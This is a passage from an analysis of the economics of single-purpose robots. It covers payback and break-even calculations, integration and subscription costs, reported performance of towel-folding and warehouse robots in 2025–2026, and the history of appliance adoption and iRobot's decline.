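| Humanoid at half a person's speed | 31,875 | 20,000 | 6,000 | +5,875 |
| Humanoid on two shifts | 42,500 | 20,000 | 12,000 | +10,500 |
| $25,000 robot, two-year life, ten per operator | 21,250 | 12,500 | 10,000 | −1,250 |
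| One-task arm, busy 24 hours a day | 56,160 | 20,000 | 16,180 | +19,980 |
| One-task arm, busy 8 hours a day | 18,720 | 20,000 | 11,180 | −12,460 |

The arm looks much better than Holson's humanoid, mostly because it runs for more hours. The arm is slower, and the humanoid would earn more if it could also run day and night for three years. A single-purpose design makes long hours practical. An arm bolted to a table draws power from the wall, and a restricted setting reduces the number of interventions, so fewer people are needed overnight. Much of this advantage disappears if the customer works only one shift.

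### Integration cost

The $20,000 setup cost in this example is low. *Models Matter* notes that industrial installations usually also need vision systems, custom tooling and a purpose-built cell.

The consultancy BCG estimated in 2015 that hardware and software made up a quarter of the total cost of a spot-welding robot. Integration cost about $46,000 on average, down from $81,000 ten years earlier. Peripheral equipment such as sensors and safety barriers typically cost more than the robot itself.

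In more recent figures, the cost of integration depends heavily on how unusual the job is. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that integrating robots into a unique new line for welding car bodies costs four to six times as much as the robots themselves, while integrating them into standardized car-industry equipment costs about 70% as much as the robots. A $30,000 robot would therefore cost $150,000 to $210,000 installed on the unique line and about $51,000 installed in standardized equipment. With the laundry's $39,980 of yearly savings, the payback period would be about four to five years for the unique line and 15 months for the standardized equipment.

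The cost of integration also recurs. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020), in *The State of Industrial Robotics*, interviewed robot makers, integrators and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy, and found that even a small change to a production line could mean calling the integrators back to redesign the robot's cell. One large integrator told them that robots are now inexpensive but integration is not. Large factories can spread the cost over long production runs, but small firms that make many products in small batches often can't justify it.

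Small firms are unattractive to integrators too, because a small site is likely to need only one or two robots, according to ABI Research's *The Unrealizable Promise of Robotics Democratization*. The executive director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center said in 2022 that slightly under 10% of American manufacturers had industrial robots, partly because of high integration costs, MIT Sloan reports.

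Buying a finished appliance avoids most of this cost. Suppose the fixtures, software and safety tests for a towel-folding cell cost $300,000. A laundry that commissions its own cell pays the full amount, while a maker that sells 500 identical cells can cover it by adding $600 to the price of each.

Chris Stergiou, a manufacturing consultant, argues for single-purpose robots in Robotics 24/7, using the example of computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts. Factories can already buy a robot arm to load and unload these machines, but each purchase becomes a custom project with its own tooling and training. He proposes that the makers of cutting machines build the loader in. The factory would then buy one machine from one supplier and calculate one return on it, and the arm would need only the joints, reach and strength for that machine. He compares this to the 1980s, when many businesses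 bought a word-processing or publishing system instead of a general computer.

But the maker can avoid integration costs only if its customers' sites are alike. Early warehouse picking robots were finished products in many respects, yet Knuhtsen and colleagues put the cost of fitting each cell into a line at $90,000 to $180,000. The robots also had to exchange data with each warehouse's inventory software, and an outside integrator might charge hundreds of thousands of dollars to connect them. A dishwashing robot doesn't need this connection, since restaurants don't track plates in a database.

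Makers also get better at installing robots. In testimony to Congress, Helper (2026), an economist at Case Western Reserve University, quoted the chief executive of the robotics company Formic as saying that the company had cut its cost of deploying a robot by about 60%, mostly through experience in more than 100 facilities.

### How many units the maker has to sell

The maker has to recover what it spent on development before it sold anything:

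break-even volume = development cost ÷ margin per unit

The margin per unit is the price minus the cost of building, installing and supporting one machine. Suppose the laundry's arm sells for $60,000, costs its maker $45,000 and took $15 million to develop. The maker breaks even after 1,000 sales. If repairs under warranty add $5,000 per machine, the margin drops by a third and the break-even volume rises to 1,500.

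A robot can be very valuable to each customer and still lose money for its maker if there are too few customers. For example, a robot for a specialized chemical plant might save $200,000 a year, sell for $300,000, and cost $150,000 to make, after $15 million in development. Its payback period would be 18 months, the same as the laundry arm's, and its margin would be ten times as large. Its maker would need only 100 sales to recover the development cost. But if there are 60 such plants in the world, the maker would lose $6 million even if every plant bought one.

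The maker could charge more. If all 60 plants bought the robot, a price of $400,000 would cover the development cost. But if only half of them buy, the price has to rise to $650,000, which is more than the $600,000 the robot saves in three years. The laundry arm needs far more customers, but if there are 50,000 suitable laundries, it breaks even when 2% of them buy one.

Customers face a similar threshold in their own production. Fang and colleagues define the smallest batch worth producing as the fixed cost plus the cost of switching to a new product, divided by the profit on each item. A robot that takes a week to reprogram therefore makes sense only for long runs. General-purpose robots could have an advantage here, because a robot that learns a new product in minutes makes small batches worthwhile.

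### Research on minimum scale

The most detailed study of this threshold concerns software. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks, such as checking products for defects, American firms could do more cheaply with computer vision than with workers. They found 420 such tasks in a government database of occupations, surveyed people familiar with each one about how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of a system that would match that accuracy. They assumed that a system takes $1,765,000 of engineering to build, costs $242,840 a year to maintain and lasts five years. Data and computing are extra, and their cost rises steeply with the accuracy required.

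Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery, where checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time. A bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each spends about $14,000 a year on this task, too little to justify a system that costs millions. A system reaches what they call minimum viable scale when it has enough work that it costs the same as human labour.

By one estimate, automation was worthwhile for only 23% of the wages that firms paid for visual tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. The share of wages rose to 49% if data and computing were free and only a small engineering team was needed. It rose to 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole economy.

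The bakery shows why. If a little over 40 such bakeries shared a system, their savings over five years would cover its engineering and maintenance, but the vendor would still have to find and persuade them. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that any vendor would win more than a fraction of its market, and expected falling costs to spread automation more than shared services would. Their numbers are now out of date, since they rest on 2022 wages and the AI models of the time. For about 40% of the tasks, they also had to extrapolate costs to accuracies beyond their data.

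Several of the same researchers have since refined the model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They estimate that a firm building its own systems would find 10.8% of its spending on visual work worth automating, and only 2.4% worth automating fully. If all firms in an industry group share one system, the 10.8% rises to 96.7%. The 96.7% is an upper limit, because the model leaves out the cost of getting every firm to sign up.

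The results apply only partly to robots. Sharing a program widely can make nearly any task worth automating, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Each extra robot costs thousands of dollars, so its maker can spread the development cost across buyers but not the hardware cost. The laundry with two hours of folding a day would lose money on the arm even if developing it had cost nothing.

The finding about partial automation carries over more directly. The last few points of accuracy are the most expensive, so it can be cheapest to build a robot that handles the easy items and leaves the awkward ones to a person. Warehouses already do this. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that 25% of Amazon's catalogue is on a list of items its picking robots should not attempt. In a laundry where someone is already working nearby, the robot can set aside odd-shaped towels at little cost. This also works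 on an unstaffed night shift if the robot can leave those towels for the morning.

### Buying, leasing and subscribing

A business can buy a robot outright, lease it for a fixed term or pay a subscription that covers the hardware, repairs and remote supervision. The terms determine who loses money if the robot performs worse than expected.

The busy laundry can buy the arm for $60,000, lease it for three years at $2,000 a month, or subscribe for $3,500 a month. If it buys or leases, it also pays for service and supervision. The table shows the laundry's total gain or loss, assuming that it can end the subscription at any time but not the lease, and that a used arm has no resale value.

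| | Arm works for three years | Laundry stops using it after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | +$60,000 | −$20,000 |
| Lease | +$48,000 | −$32,000 |
| Subscription | +$28,000 | +$9,500 |

Buying is best if all goes well. The lease avoids the upfront cost, but the laundry has to keep paying even if the robot is bad. The subscription protects the laundry against a bad robot, but costs $32,000 more than buying over three years.

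Some buyers have good reasons to want that insurance. Helper points out that a small manufacturer may hesitate to automate because it doesn't know whether its customers will order enough to keep the machine busy. Unlike a loan, a subscription the firm can cancel removes that risk.

The risk passes to the maker. If the arm costs $45,000 to build and install, and service and remote supervision cost $11,500 a year, the maker needs about 18 months of fees to recover its money. If the laundry cancels after 12 months, the maker is $14,500 short unless it can move the arm to another laundry, which is easier with a standard appliance than with a cell built for one site. Even if nobody cancels, the maker needs $45 million to put 1,000 arms into service.

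Some companies charge for robots by the hour, the way an agency charges for a temporary worker. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that such robots can bring in revenue within days, but that investors often subsidize the remote workers who help run them, so today's hourly prices may not last.

Charging by the hour also can't make up for a lack of work. If the arm works at a quarter of a person's speed and a person costs $30 an hour, the laundry should pay at most $7.50 per robot hour. At the $60,000 price, hardware, service and remote supervision cost about $4.20 an hour if the arm runs day and night, and $10.60 if it runs eight hours a day. At the smaller laundry, either the laundry or the robot's supplier therefore loses money under any payment plan.

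Even so, the International Federation of Robotics' *Automation and the Future of Work* reports a clear trend towards renting construction robots as a service, to make it easier for customers to start using them. It also finds that companies with single-task construction robots are more successful commercially than those with multi-purpose ones.

### Households

Most households don't pay anyone to vacuum or fold laundry, so a robot saves them no wages and has no payback period in the strict sense. It is worth what they would pay to save time and avoid a chore they dislike. The exception is a household that already pays a cleaner and cuts the cleaner's hours.

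The robot vacuum cleaner in the earlier example saves its owner 21 minutes a week, or about 18 hours a year. To someone who values an hour at $15, that time is worth about $270, so a $500 robot would earn back its price in under two years. Some owners may be glad to have the robot even if it saves them no time, because they hate vacuuming more than tidying or like having the floor cleaned every day.

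Each home also has little of any one chore to do. At $15 an hour, a robot that saves an hour of folding a week is worth $780 a year. The $60,000 arm would have to save about 26 hours a week to cover its hardware cost over three years. A robot at Nori A3's price of $1,688 would have to save about 43 minutes a week over the same period, if it could do the chore without help.

A home robot therefore has to be cheap (the first Roomba sold for $199), so its maker earns only a small margin on each one. At a margin of $50, a maker that spent $15 million on development has to sell 300,000 robots to recover that money.

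## How well do single-purpose robots work in 2026?

The towel-folding arm in the payback example worked at a quarter of a person's speed. Two companies that build folding robots now report speeds well over half a person's. Laundry is a good job for checking such claims because several companies have published figures for it. Until recently, most robots also couldn't fold it. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* explains that cloth crumples and creases unpredictably when a gripper touches it, while a box keeps its shape.

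### Napkins and towels

Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, sells folding robots to laundries, hotels and restaurants. In April 2025 it announced that a pair of stationary arms had folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours without human help. It reported a success rate of 99.4% and 60% of a person's throughput. In a post copied on the site SuperX, co-founder Jason Ma gave the count as more than 850 and said the client rated the quality 4.3 out of 5. SiliconANGLE (2025) calls the run an internal test and gives the count as more than 700.

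Even at the highest count, the robot folded about 35 napkins an hour, or one every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of a person's speed, a person folds 59 an hour, about one a minute. People can fold a napkin into quarters much faster than that, so the 60% figure makes sense only if the fold was more elaborate. That is plausible, since Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, says the robot folded to restaurant standards.

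A 99.4% success rate on 850 napkins means about five failures, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the failures were independent, the robot's true success rate could be anywhere from about 98.6% to 99.8%.

Dyna's larger result comes from a paying customer, Monster Laundry. Epoch AI reports that Dyna's robot there folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a 99% quality acceptance rate. That is about 2,200 towels a day, with about 22 rejected. Smith, writing for the website Aigazine, says a single robot did the work at a self-service laundry in Sacramento and saved hundreds of staff hours.

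Dyna's robots run up to 16 hours a day at customers' sites, according to heise online, so a single robot would have needed to fold 139 towels an hour to do this. That is four times the napkin folder's rate, though a towel needs fewer and simpler folds. If 139 an hour is again 60% of a person's speed, a person folds about 230 an hour and the robot saved the staff about 860 hours, which fits Smith's "hundreds". But heise online's reporter watched a Dyna robot at the CES trade show in 2026, found it slow and saw it take up to five tries to catch a corner. A robot that often needs several tries can't fold a towel every 26 seconds, so Monster Laundry may have had more than one.

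The French start-up Gobano Robotics reported a similar test in November 2026. Its robot spent 18 hours in an industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap and folding them (DeGeurin 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). By Gobano's count, it succeeded 99.5% of the time and reached 68% of a worker's throughput. The laundry belongs to the Henri Wartner Group (Nikitas 2026, *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, HuffPost Greece). If the robot misses its grip or the towel lands in an unexpected position, it checks the result and can start again without help.

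A robot that folds for 18 hours a day at 68% of a worker's speed replaces about 12 hours of labour. If the laundry in the payback example had that much folding to do six days a week, the robot would save it about $115,000 a year at $30 an hour, before running costs. Even at $120,000, twice the price assumed there, the robot would pay for itself in about 15 months with the same running costs. This assumes that the robot performs as well every day as it did in the one shift Gobano measured.

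### What one failure in 200 costs

A success rate of 99.5% means one failure per 200 towels. Gobano's 68% is relative to a worker's speed. If a worker folds 230 towels an hour, as the Sacramento figures imply, the robot folds about 2,800 in 18 hours and fails on 14 of them, or one every 77 minutes. If a worker's time costs $30 an hour, the robot's output for the shift is worth about $367. The cost of the 14 failures depends on what happens after each one.

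| After a failure | Time lost per shift | Cost per shift |
|---|---|---|
| The robot notices and refolds the towel | 5 minutes of robot time | $2 |
| The robot does not notice, so a worker checks every towel for two seconds and refolds the bad ones | 98 minutes of a worker's time | $49 |
| The robot stops, and a worker takes six minutes to restart it | 84 minutes for both | $71 |
| The robot stops, and nobody is there | Everything after the first 77 minutes, on average | $341 |

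Gobano's robot must have kept working after some of its failures, because if it had stopped at each one, its chance of getting through the shift alone would have been less than one in a million. To have a 90% chance of folding 2,800 towels without stopping, a robot must stop no more than about once in 27,000 towels. A laundry that wants to leave a robot alone overnight therefore needs to know how often it stops, which cannot be worked out from its success rate. A robot that misfolds 2% of towels and never stops would be more useful at night than one that misfolds none but jams once in 1,000.

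One long run without help is also weaker evidence than it seems. A robot that needs help every eight hours on average, at random times, still has a 5% chance of lasting 24 hours without any. So Dyna's napkin run is fairly good evidence that its robot needs help less than once every eight hours, but not of much more. Gobano's shorter run is equally good evidence that its robot needs help less than once every six hours.

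Even these cautious figures would be good enough for the payback example, where one remote operator looks after 20 robots. If each robot needed help once every eight hours, the operator would get 2.5 calls an hour, which at six minutes each would take up a quarter of the operator's time. The example would fail if many calls needed someone on site.

### Feeding a folding machine instead

Large laundries already have machines that fold towels very fast, and the remaining manual job is feeding them. A robot that only feeds the machine has a narrower task than Dyna's or Gobano's, because it picks up a towel and spreads it out but doesn't fold it.

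The Munich company Sewts sells such a robot, called VELUM. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023), a Bavarian textile-rental company has used it since November 2022 and processes an average of 500 to 600 textiles an hour with it. That is about four times the rate that one robot in Sacramento would have needed. FANUC, which makes VELUM's arms, reports up to 700 towels an hour at another laundry in its customer story *Wäscherei Aschenbrenner GmbH*. That laundry bought the system because it could not find enough staff. Sewts estimates a payback period of one and a half to two and a half years, according to FANUC's *Intelligent Robots for Commercial Laundries*.

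The Australian laundry group CLS uses the same division of labour. Its robot picks a washed towel out of a hopper, shakes it, flattens it and feeds it into a folding machine, according to the national science agency CSIRO. CLS handles about 700,000 towels and sheets a week. At that scale, a 0.5% failure rate would mean 3,500 failed items a week, which staff would have to deal with if the robot could not correct itself.

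A robot that does its own folding makes more sense where there is no folding machine, as in a small laundry that takes in towels from gyms and hair salons. It is slower, but the owner does not have to buy or find room for a second machine. For an industrial laundry like the one in Gobano's test, a fair comparison would include a feeder plus a folding machine, as well as a worker.

### Mixed household clothes

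Clothes are harder to fold than towels and napkins, which have four corners and come in a few sizes. Clothes have sleeves, buttons and linings, and can come out of the dryer inside out. Epoch AI reports that Dyna's improved model folds roughly 40 shirts of different fabrics and sizes an hour, compared with the 139 towels an hour estimated above. Physical Intelligence's robot is about five times slower than a person on towels, at least ten times slower on jeans and about twenty times slower on an inside-out T-shirt.

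Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* shows how much work it takes to teach a robot to fold even one kind of garment. The company, which hosts open AI models, published its whole method. It worked with eight two-armed robots, collected about 131 hours of demonstrations and used more than 5,000 hours of GPU time on dozens of training runs. The trained robot folds a random T-shirt correctly 90% of the time. In a load of 30 T-shirts it would misfold about three, which an owner could refold in a minute. A commercial laundry that processed 2,800 a day would have about 280 to find and refold.

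A household can forgive a bad fold more easily than a business can, but it needs the robot to handle whatever is in the basket. The San Francisco company Weave Robotics is taking orders for an $8,000 home robot that pairs socks and folds most clothing, towels and pillowcases, but not large blankets or bedsheets, according to KTVU's *San Francisco tech company debuts laundry-folding robot*. Its stationary model, Isaac 0, takes 30 to 90 minutes a load, Electronics360 (2026) reports. A person steps in remotely for the awkward items, according to the laundry-software company Cents. (Weave is also taking pre-orders for Isaac 1, a mobile successor, as Morgan (2026), in *Forget the LG CLOiD*, reports.)

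The price is hard to justify by time saved alone. If an hour of folding a week is worth $780 a year, as in the earlier household example, an $8,000 robot takes more than ten years to pay for itself, even if it does all the folding.

Some robots can handle unfamiliar clothes and places. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model folded 50 items that were new to it in a home that was also new to it, and Dyna has run its robot in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. But speed and reliability fall as the clothes get more varied. Cents says folding robots currently suit laundries with a high, steady volume of particular garments, and expects any laundry that installs one to adjust its operations.

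### Warehouses

Among object-handling jobs, robots are most firmly established in picking and packing. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks items from storage shelves and stows them in compartments. It handles books and bottles as well as bags of sweets, which it has to hold gently, and it rarely needs to call a person for help with an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from shipping containers, apparently faster than people do. The clothing company Gap uses it in its warehouses. An employee has to bring Stretch to each container, and it then unloads by itself.

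Epoch AI interviewed roboticists, who put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. A robot at 99% fails ten times as often as one at 99.9%.

Epoch AI estimates that a Stretch costs between $300,000 and $500,000. At $400,000, before service costs, it would take more than five years to pay for itself if it replaced one worker who costs $75,000 a year, but 16 months if it did the work of two such workers on each of two shifts. Stretch therefore makes economic sense for warehouses that receive containers all day, but not for a shop that gets one delivery a week.

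Companies are trying to use humanoids for the same work. Figure, an American company, filmed its humanoid sorting packages on a conveyor belt for an uncut hour. The robot was about 95% accurate and four times slower than an average worker. Endurance is also a problem. Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis told Schneider, in *The Robots Are Here*, that the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, could once carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before cooling down for half an hour or more. It now works for five to ten minutes and rests for ten to fifteen. At best, it works half the time, while a fixed robot arm can run all night.

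### Kitchens and offices

Restaurants are the other main place where businesses pay for robots that handle objects. Armstrong's robot washes dishes, and Miso's Flippy works at the fry station. Zippy, a robot arm that cooks meat on a hot plate, works at roughly 60% of human speed, and its users include a chef with two Michelin stars. People still peel and cut the ingredients, and the robot does the part of cooking that is easiest to standardize.

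Commercial cleaning is much further behind. By early 2026, Loki Robotics had run wheeled, one-armed cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in company offices for more than six months. People had to operate them remotely in many unusual situations, and the robots took roughly ten times as long as a person to take out a bag of rubbish. If they were that slow at everything, an eight-hour shift would replace 48 minutes of a cleaner's work, worth $24 at $30 an hour. An hour of a remote operator's help during that shift would cost more than the work was worth.

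Few companies publish how much human help their robots need. One that does, a start-up offering robots as restaurant assistants, packers, pickers, folders and hosts, expects about 70% autonomy in its first installations, CCStartup reports. If that means a person steers the other 30% of the time, one operator can run at most three robots, compared with 20 in the laundry example. The start-up also needs eight to twelve weeks to deploy a robot and up to 50 hours of recorded data for some tasks. The customer or the maker has to pay for that work at every site where it has to be repeated.

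In an August 2026 press release, Dyna Robotics announced that its second model, DYNA-2, works at new sites at production speed and quality without additional training there. If this holds up in ordinary installations, it would lower the maker's costs more than another percentage point of success rate would.

### Epoch AI's ratings and what has changed since

Epoch AI's March 2026 review rated 14 tasks on a five-step scale.

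| Rating | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
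| Pilot deployment | Robots do the real job in a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially, with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

Of the eleven tasks that centre on handling objects, only picking and placing reached production. Epoch AI defined most of the tasks more broadly than an appliance maker would, so a robot can succeed commercially by doing part of a task that robots in general are far from mastering. The cooking task requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. The kitchen task combines loading the dishwasher, putting things away and wiping surfaces. Flippy and Armstrong's robot would fail both tasks, but restaurants pay for these robots.

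Later evidence has changed the picture for several tasks:

- **Laundry.** Gobano's shift adds a second company to Dyna's in industrial and commercial towel folding, so towels and napkins alone now deserve at least "pilot deployment". Epoch AI's rating still fits the full task, which includes sheets and sweaters.
- **Tidying.** In March, Epoch AI had no sign that Figure's humanoid could tidy in unfamiliar places. In September 2026 Figure's newer control model, Helix 2.5, succeeded on 56% of tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes, with 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys, according to Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. So the robot does transfer to new homes, but it fails too often to be left alone.
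- **Precise insertion.** Dyna reports that DYNA-2 raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. That is rapid progress, but it still means a failure every five to ten attempts.
- **Cables.** The battery maker CATL had already claimed 99% reliability and human speed for its connector-inserting humanoids. In June 2026 Niko Ciminelli, an adviser to SemiAnalysis, told Schneider that robots would start cabling data centres as early as that year, using custom-made grippers and custom-trained models. That would be another narrow product, and it would not show that a robot can wire the inside of a cramped PC.

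Ciminelli expects deployments in 2026 to cover only "a very specific subset of tasks", but expects general models to make a wide range of coarse handling jobs practical within two to three years.

### Evidence from customers and outsiders

Almost all of these figures come from companies that sell the robots, or from their suppliers. The 99.9% figure for warehouses comes from interviews, not logs. Brief outside observations, such as heise online's at CES, can be unflattering, but a few minutes at a trade show are a poor sample, and the setting is unfamiliar. An independent tester could settle much of this by watching a robot fold a customer's own laundry for a week and counting towels, retries, rejected folds and visits from staff.

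The most important missing figure is how often people had to intervene. Dyna reported no interventions during its 24-hour napkin run, but the published figures for the three months in Sacramento are only a towel count and an acceptance rate. A buyer would also want to know how many hours the robot ran and how often someone had to restart it. Remote help is easy to overlook because the customer's staff never see the person providing it.

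Most published customer accounts come from the seller. In its story about the Aschenbrenner laundry, FANUC promises a quick return on investment, but the laundry's financial records would be better evidence. Smith reports that Monster Laundry's owner was so pleased with the robot that it was nicknamed "Sophie Swiftfold". This is a good sign, but people also grow fond of robot vacuum cleaners that save them little time.

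Renewal rates would be harder to fake. After a year of renting a robot, a laundry knows how much time its staff spend loading it, clearing its faults and refolding towels, and can compare the subscription fee with the wages it has saved. Makers that rent out robots know how many of these customers renew, but rarely publish the number.

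## Which single-purpose machines grew into large markets?

Laundries and restaurants have not rented robots for long enough to show whether a large industry will follow. Older single-purpose machines have had decades to spread, and their histories show how fast such machines find buyers, what stops them, and whether the company that started the market earns most of the profit. This section covers only machines already known to have succeeded, so a founder can't use them to estimate the odds of success.

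### Washing machines and dishwashers

The first limit on the market for washing machines was how few homes had electricity. In 1920, 8% of American families had a washing machine, according to econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014), and only 35% had electric lighting. If all those washing machines were electric, nearly a quarter of the families with electricity already owned one.

The Pietist Schoolman's 2012 blog post *The Spread of Technology since 1900* gives the years in which American ownership of various goods passed 10% and 50%.

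| Product | 10% of homes | 50% of homes | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorder | 1985 | 1987 | 2 |
| Radio | 1926 | 1931 | 5 |
| Microwave oven | 1980 | 1985 | 5 |
| Colour television | 1966 | 1972 | 6 |
| Refrigerator | 1931 | 1942 | 11 |
| Clothes dryer | 1956 | 1970 | 14 |
| Dishwasher | 1963 | 1996 | 33 |
| Washing machine | 1930 | 1964 | 34 |

The 1964 date for 50% ownership of washing machines is doubtful. Trade figures collected by Scott and Pavlisa (2025) in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women’s Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy* put American ownership at 93% in 1959. The two series must count machines or households differently, and the true date may be years earlier. Later figures agree more closely. Gizmodo's *We’re Still Waiting On The Dishwasher Utopia* gives 71% for 1971, and a government table, *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years,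 1980-2001*, gives 74% for 1980 and 79% for 2001. In 2024 EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, found a washing machine in 85% of homes. Ownership therefore rose only 14 percentage points in the last half-century, and some of the remaining homes presumably share a laundry room or have no space.

The dishwasher spread later and levelled off at a lower share of households. Gizmodo reports that inventors had built mechanical dishwashers as early as 1850, but only 4% of American households had one in 1958, rising to 18% in 1971 and roughly 75% by the time of its article. Dishwashers spread more slowly in other rich countries. In 1990–91, 45% of American households and 11% of British ones owned a dishwasher, according to Infoplease's *Percent of Households Owning Selected Appliances*.

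### Why time-saving machines spread slowly

*Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (Bowden and Offer, 1994) found that in Britain and the United States, from the 1920s onwards, appliances for housework spread more slowly than appliances for entertainment. Television, for example, went from 5% to 50% of American homes in about five years.

Part of Bowden and Offer's explanation is that people enjoy an hour of entertainment more than they value an hour less of housework. Entertainment also reaches the whole family, while a washing machine mainly helps the person who does the washing. In the mid-twentieth century this was usually the wife, while the husband usually earned most of the money. Scott and Pavlisa found signs of this in a 1953 British survey, where an extra £10 of the wife's yearly earnings raised the chance that a household owned a washing machine by 0.19 percentage points, compared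 with 0.08 for an extra £10 of the husband's. Bowden and Offer add that entertainment appliances benefited from rapid technical innovation and falling costs.

Households can also do without a washing machine more easily than without a television. Families could send clothes to a commercial laundry, pay a washerwoman or, later, walk to a launderette. Only 9% of Danish households had their own washing machine in 1959, because apartment buildings usually provided a shared one. Households without a dishwasher can wash dishes in the sink they already have.

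Price held buyers back too. Between 1951 and 1958 the British government taxed most household durables at 50% or more of the wholesale price, to restrain demand and protect the pound. In 1959 a washing machine cost £120 to £174, or nine to thirteen weeks of a male manual worker's wages, and credit rules often required a 50% deposit. That year 29% of homes in England and Wales had a washing machine, but 70.5% had a vacuum cleaner, which was much cheaper, compared with 73% in the United States. British households were evidently willing to buy labour-saving machines they could afford.

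The microwave oven does not fit Bowden and Offer's rule well, because it saves time yet spread as fast as radio. *The household equipment revolution*, by Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, reports that the first microwave ovens went to restaurants and food companies. They were about six feet tall and cost $2,000 to $3,000 ($22,000 to $33,000 in today's money). Home models arrived in the 1970s and needed no plumbing or floor space. Their quality-adjusted price had fallen 60% by 1980. So a time-saving machine can spread quickly if it becomes cheap and is easy to install.

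The size of the time saving seems to matter less to how fast a machine's market grows than one might expect. Adamopoulou and colleagues describe a study of American farm wives in 1945–46, in which electric equipment cut the work of washing a 38-pound load from about four hours to 41 minutes. Few robots on sale today save that much time on a chore, yet the washing machine took decades to spread. Researchers have disagreed about whether these appliances reduced total housework at all. *Appliances and their impact* points out that neither side had direct data on which households owned the machines.

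The dishwasher is a better guide than the television or the smartphone to how quickly households might adopt a robot that folds laundry or washes dishes. A business might adopt one faster, because it pays wages for the work and the person who approves the purchase sees the saving in the accounts.

Many firms shared the profits from washing machines, and some early makers survived. Miele launched Europe's first mass-produced washing machine in 1901 and its first dishwasher in 1929, and still sells both kinds of machine. American makers spent heavily to create demand. In the 1920s they and their retailers sent many salesmen door to door, using methods the trade itself called "forced selling".

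### Robot vacuums and the fall of iRobot

Robot vacuum cleaners have sold more units than any other kind of robot. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 at $199 and sold it directly to households without selling to businesses first. According to Asplund's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, an article from the investment-research firm Sacra, the company went public in 2005, has sold more than 50 million Roombas and had revenue of $1.6 billion in 2021.

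The market-research firm IDC counted 32.72 million home cleaning robots shipped worldwide in 2025, up 20.1% from 2024 (*Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025*, 2026). Nearly three-quarters of them, or about 24 million, were vacuums. That fits IDC's earlier count of 17.42 million vacuums in the first three quarters, which leaves about 6.6 million for the holiday quarter.

iRobot lost its place in this growing market within months. In the first quarter of 2025 it was still the fifth-largest maker of robot vacuums, with 9.3% of shipments, by IDC (2025)'s count. Over the first half of the year it had 5.8% of all home cleaning robots, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Cleaning Robot Makers Make Clean Sweep of Global Top Four Firms*. If the two counts are consistent, iRobot's share of vacuums in the second quarter alone was about 7%. In December 2025 the company filed for Chapter 11, the American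 bankruptcy procedure for reorganizing a company, and agreed to sell itself to Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that manufactured most of its robots.

IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025) blames three things:

- **Navigation.** iRobot relied for too long on cameras to work out where the robot was. Rivals used lidar, which measures distances with a laser and works more consistently in homes with varied lighting.
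- **Price.** It kept charging premium prices while competitors sold better-equipped robots for less.
- **Finance and policy.** It had to refinance its debt, new American tariffs raised its costs, and Amazon's plan to buy it collapsed. Xu (2025) attributes the collapse to regulatory hurdles.

This is one analyst's account, written days after the bankruptcy, and the causes overlapped too much to rank. With less debt, iRobot might have had time to switch to lidar. If Amazon had completed the purchase, iRobot could have kept losing money inside a larger company.

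A maker can lose money even in a large market if competition lowers its margin and raises its development costs. Suppose price competition cuts the margin to $25 a robot, and the company must spend $30 million a year on development to keep up with rivals' new models. It then has to sell 1.2 million robots a year to break even, by the formula in the payback section. iRobot shipped about half a million robots in the first quarter of 2025. A maker that kept up that rate, nearly 2 million a year, would cover these costs, but it would lose money if its sales then halved.

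Chinese companies took over the robot vacuum market. Roborock led in the first three quarters of 2025 with 3.8 million robots, or 21.7% of shipments, and the top five makers were all Chinese, Xu reports. China exported $1.14 billion of cleaning robots in the first quarter of 2026, more than two-thirds of its robot exports by value, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese robot vacuums clean up in global rankings* (2026). Price competition may leave some of these companies with thin profits despite their high sales. Buyers have clearly gained, since robots that empty their own bins and recognize obstacles now sell at mid-range prices.

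The Roomba is mixed evidence for starting with a one-job robot. It found tens of millions of buyers, and iRobot ran a substantial business on it for about twenty years. But iRobot's shareholders benefited little from the size of the market in 2025.

### The ceiling on yearly sales

A simple formula gives the sales that a mature product can sustain:

yearly sales = possible buyers × penetration ÷ product life

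The first two terms give the number of machines in use, if each buyer owns one. Dividing by the product life gives the number that need replacing each year.

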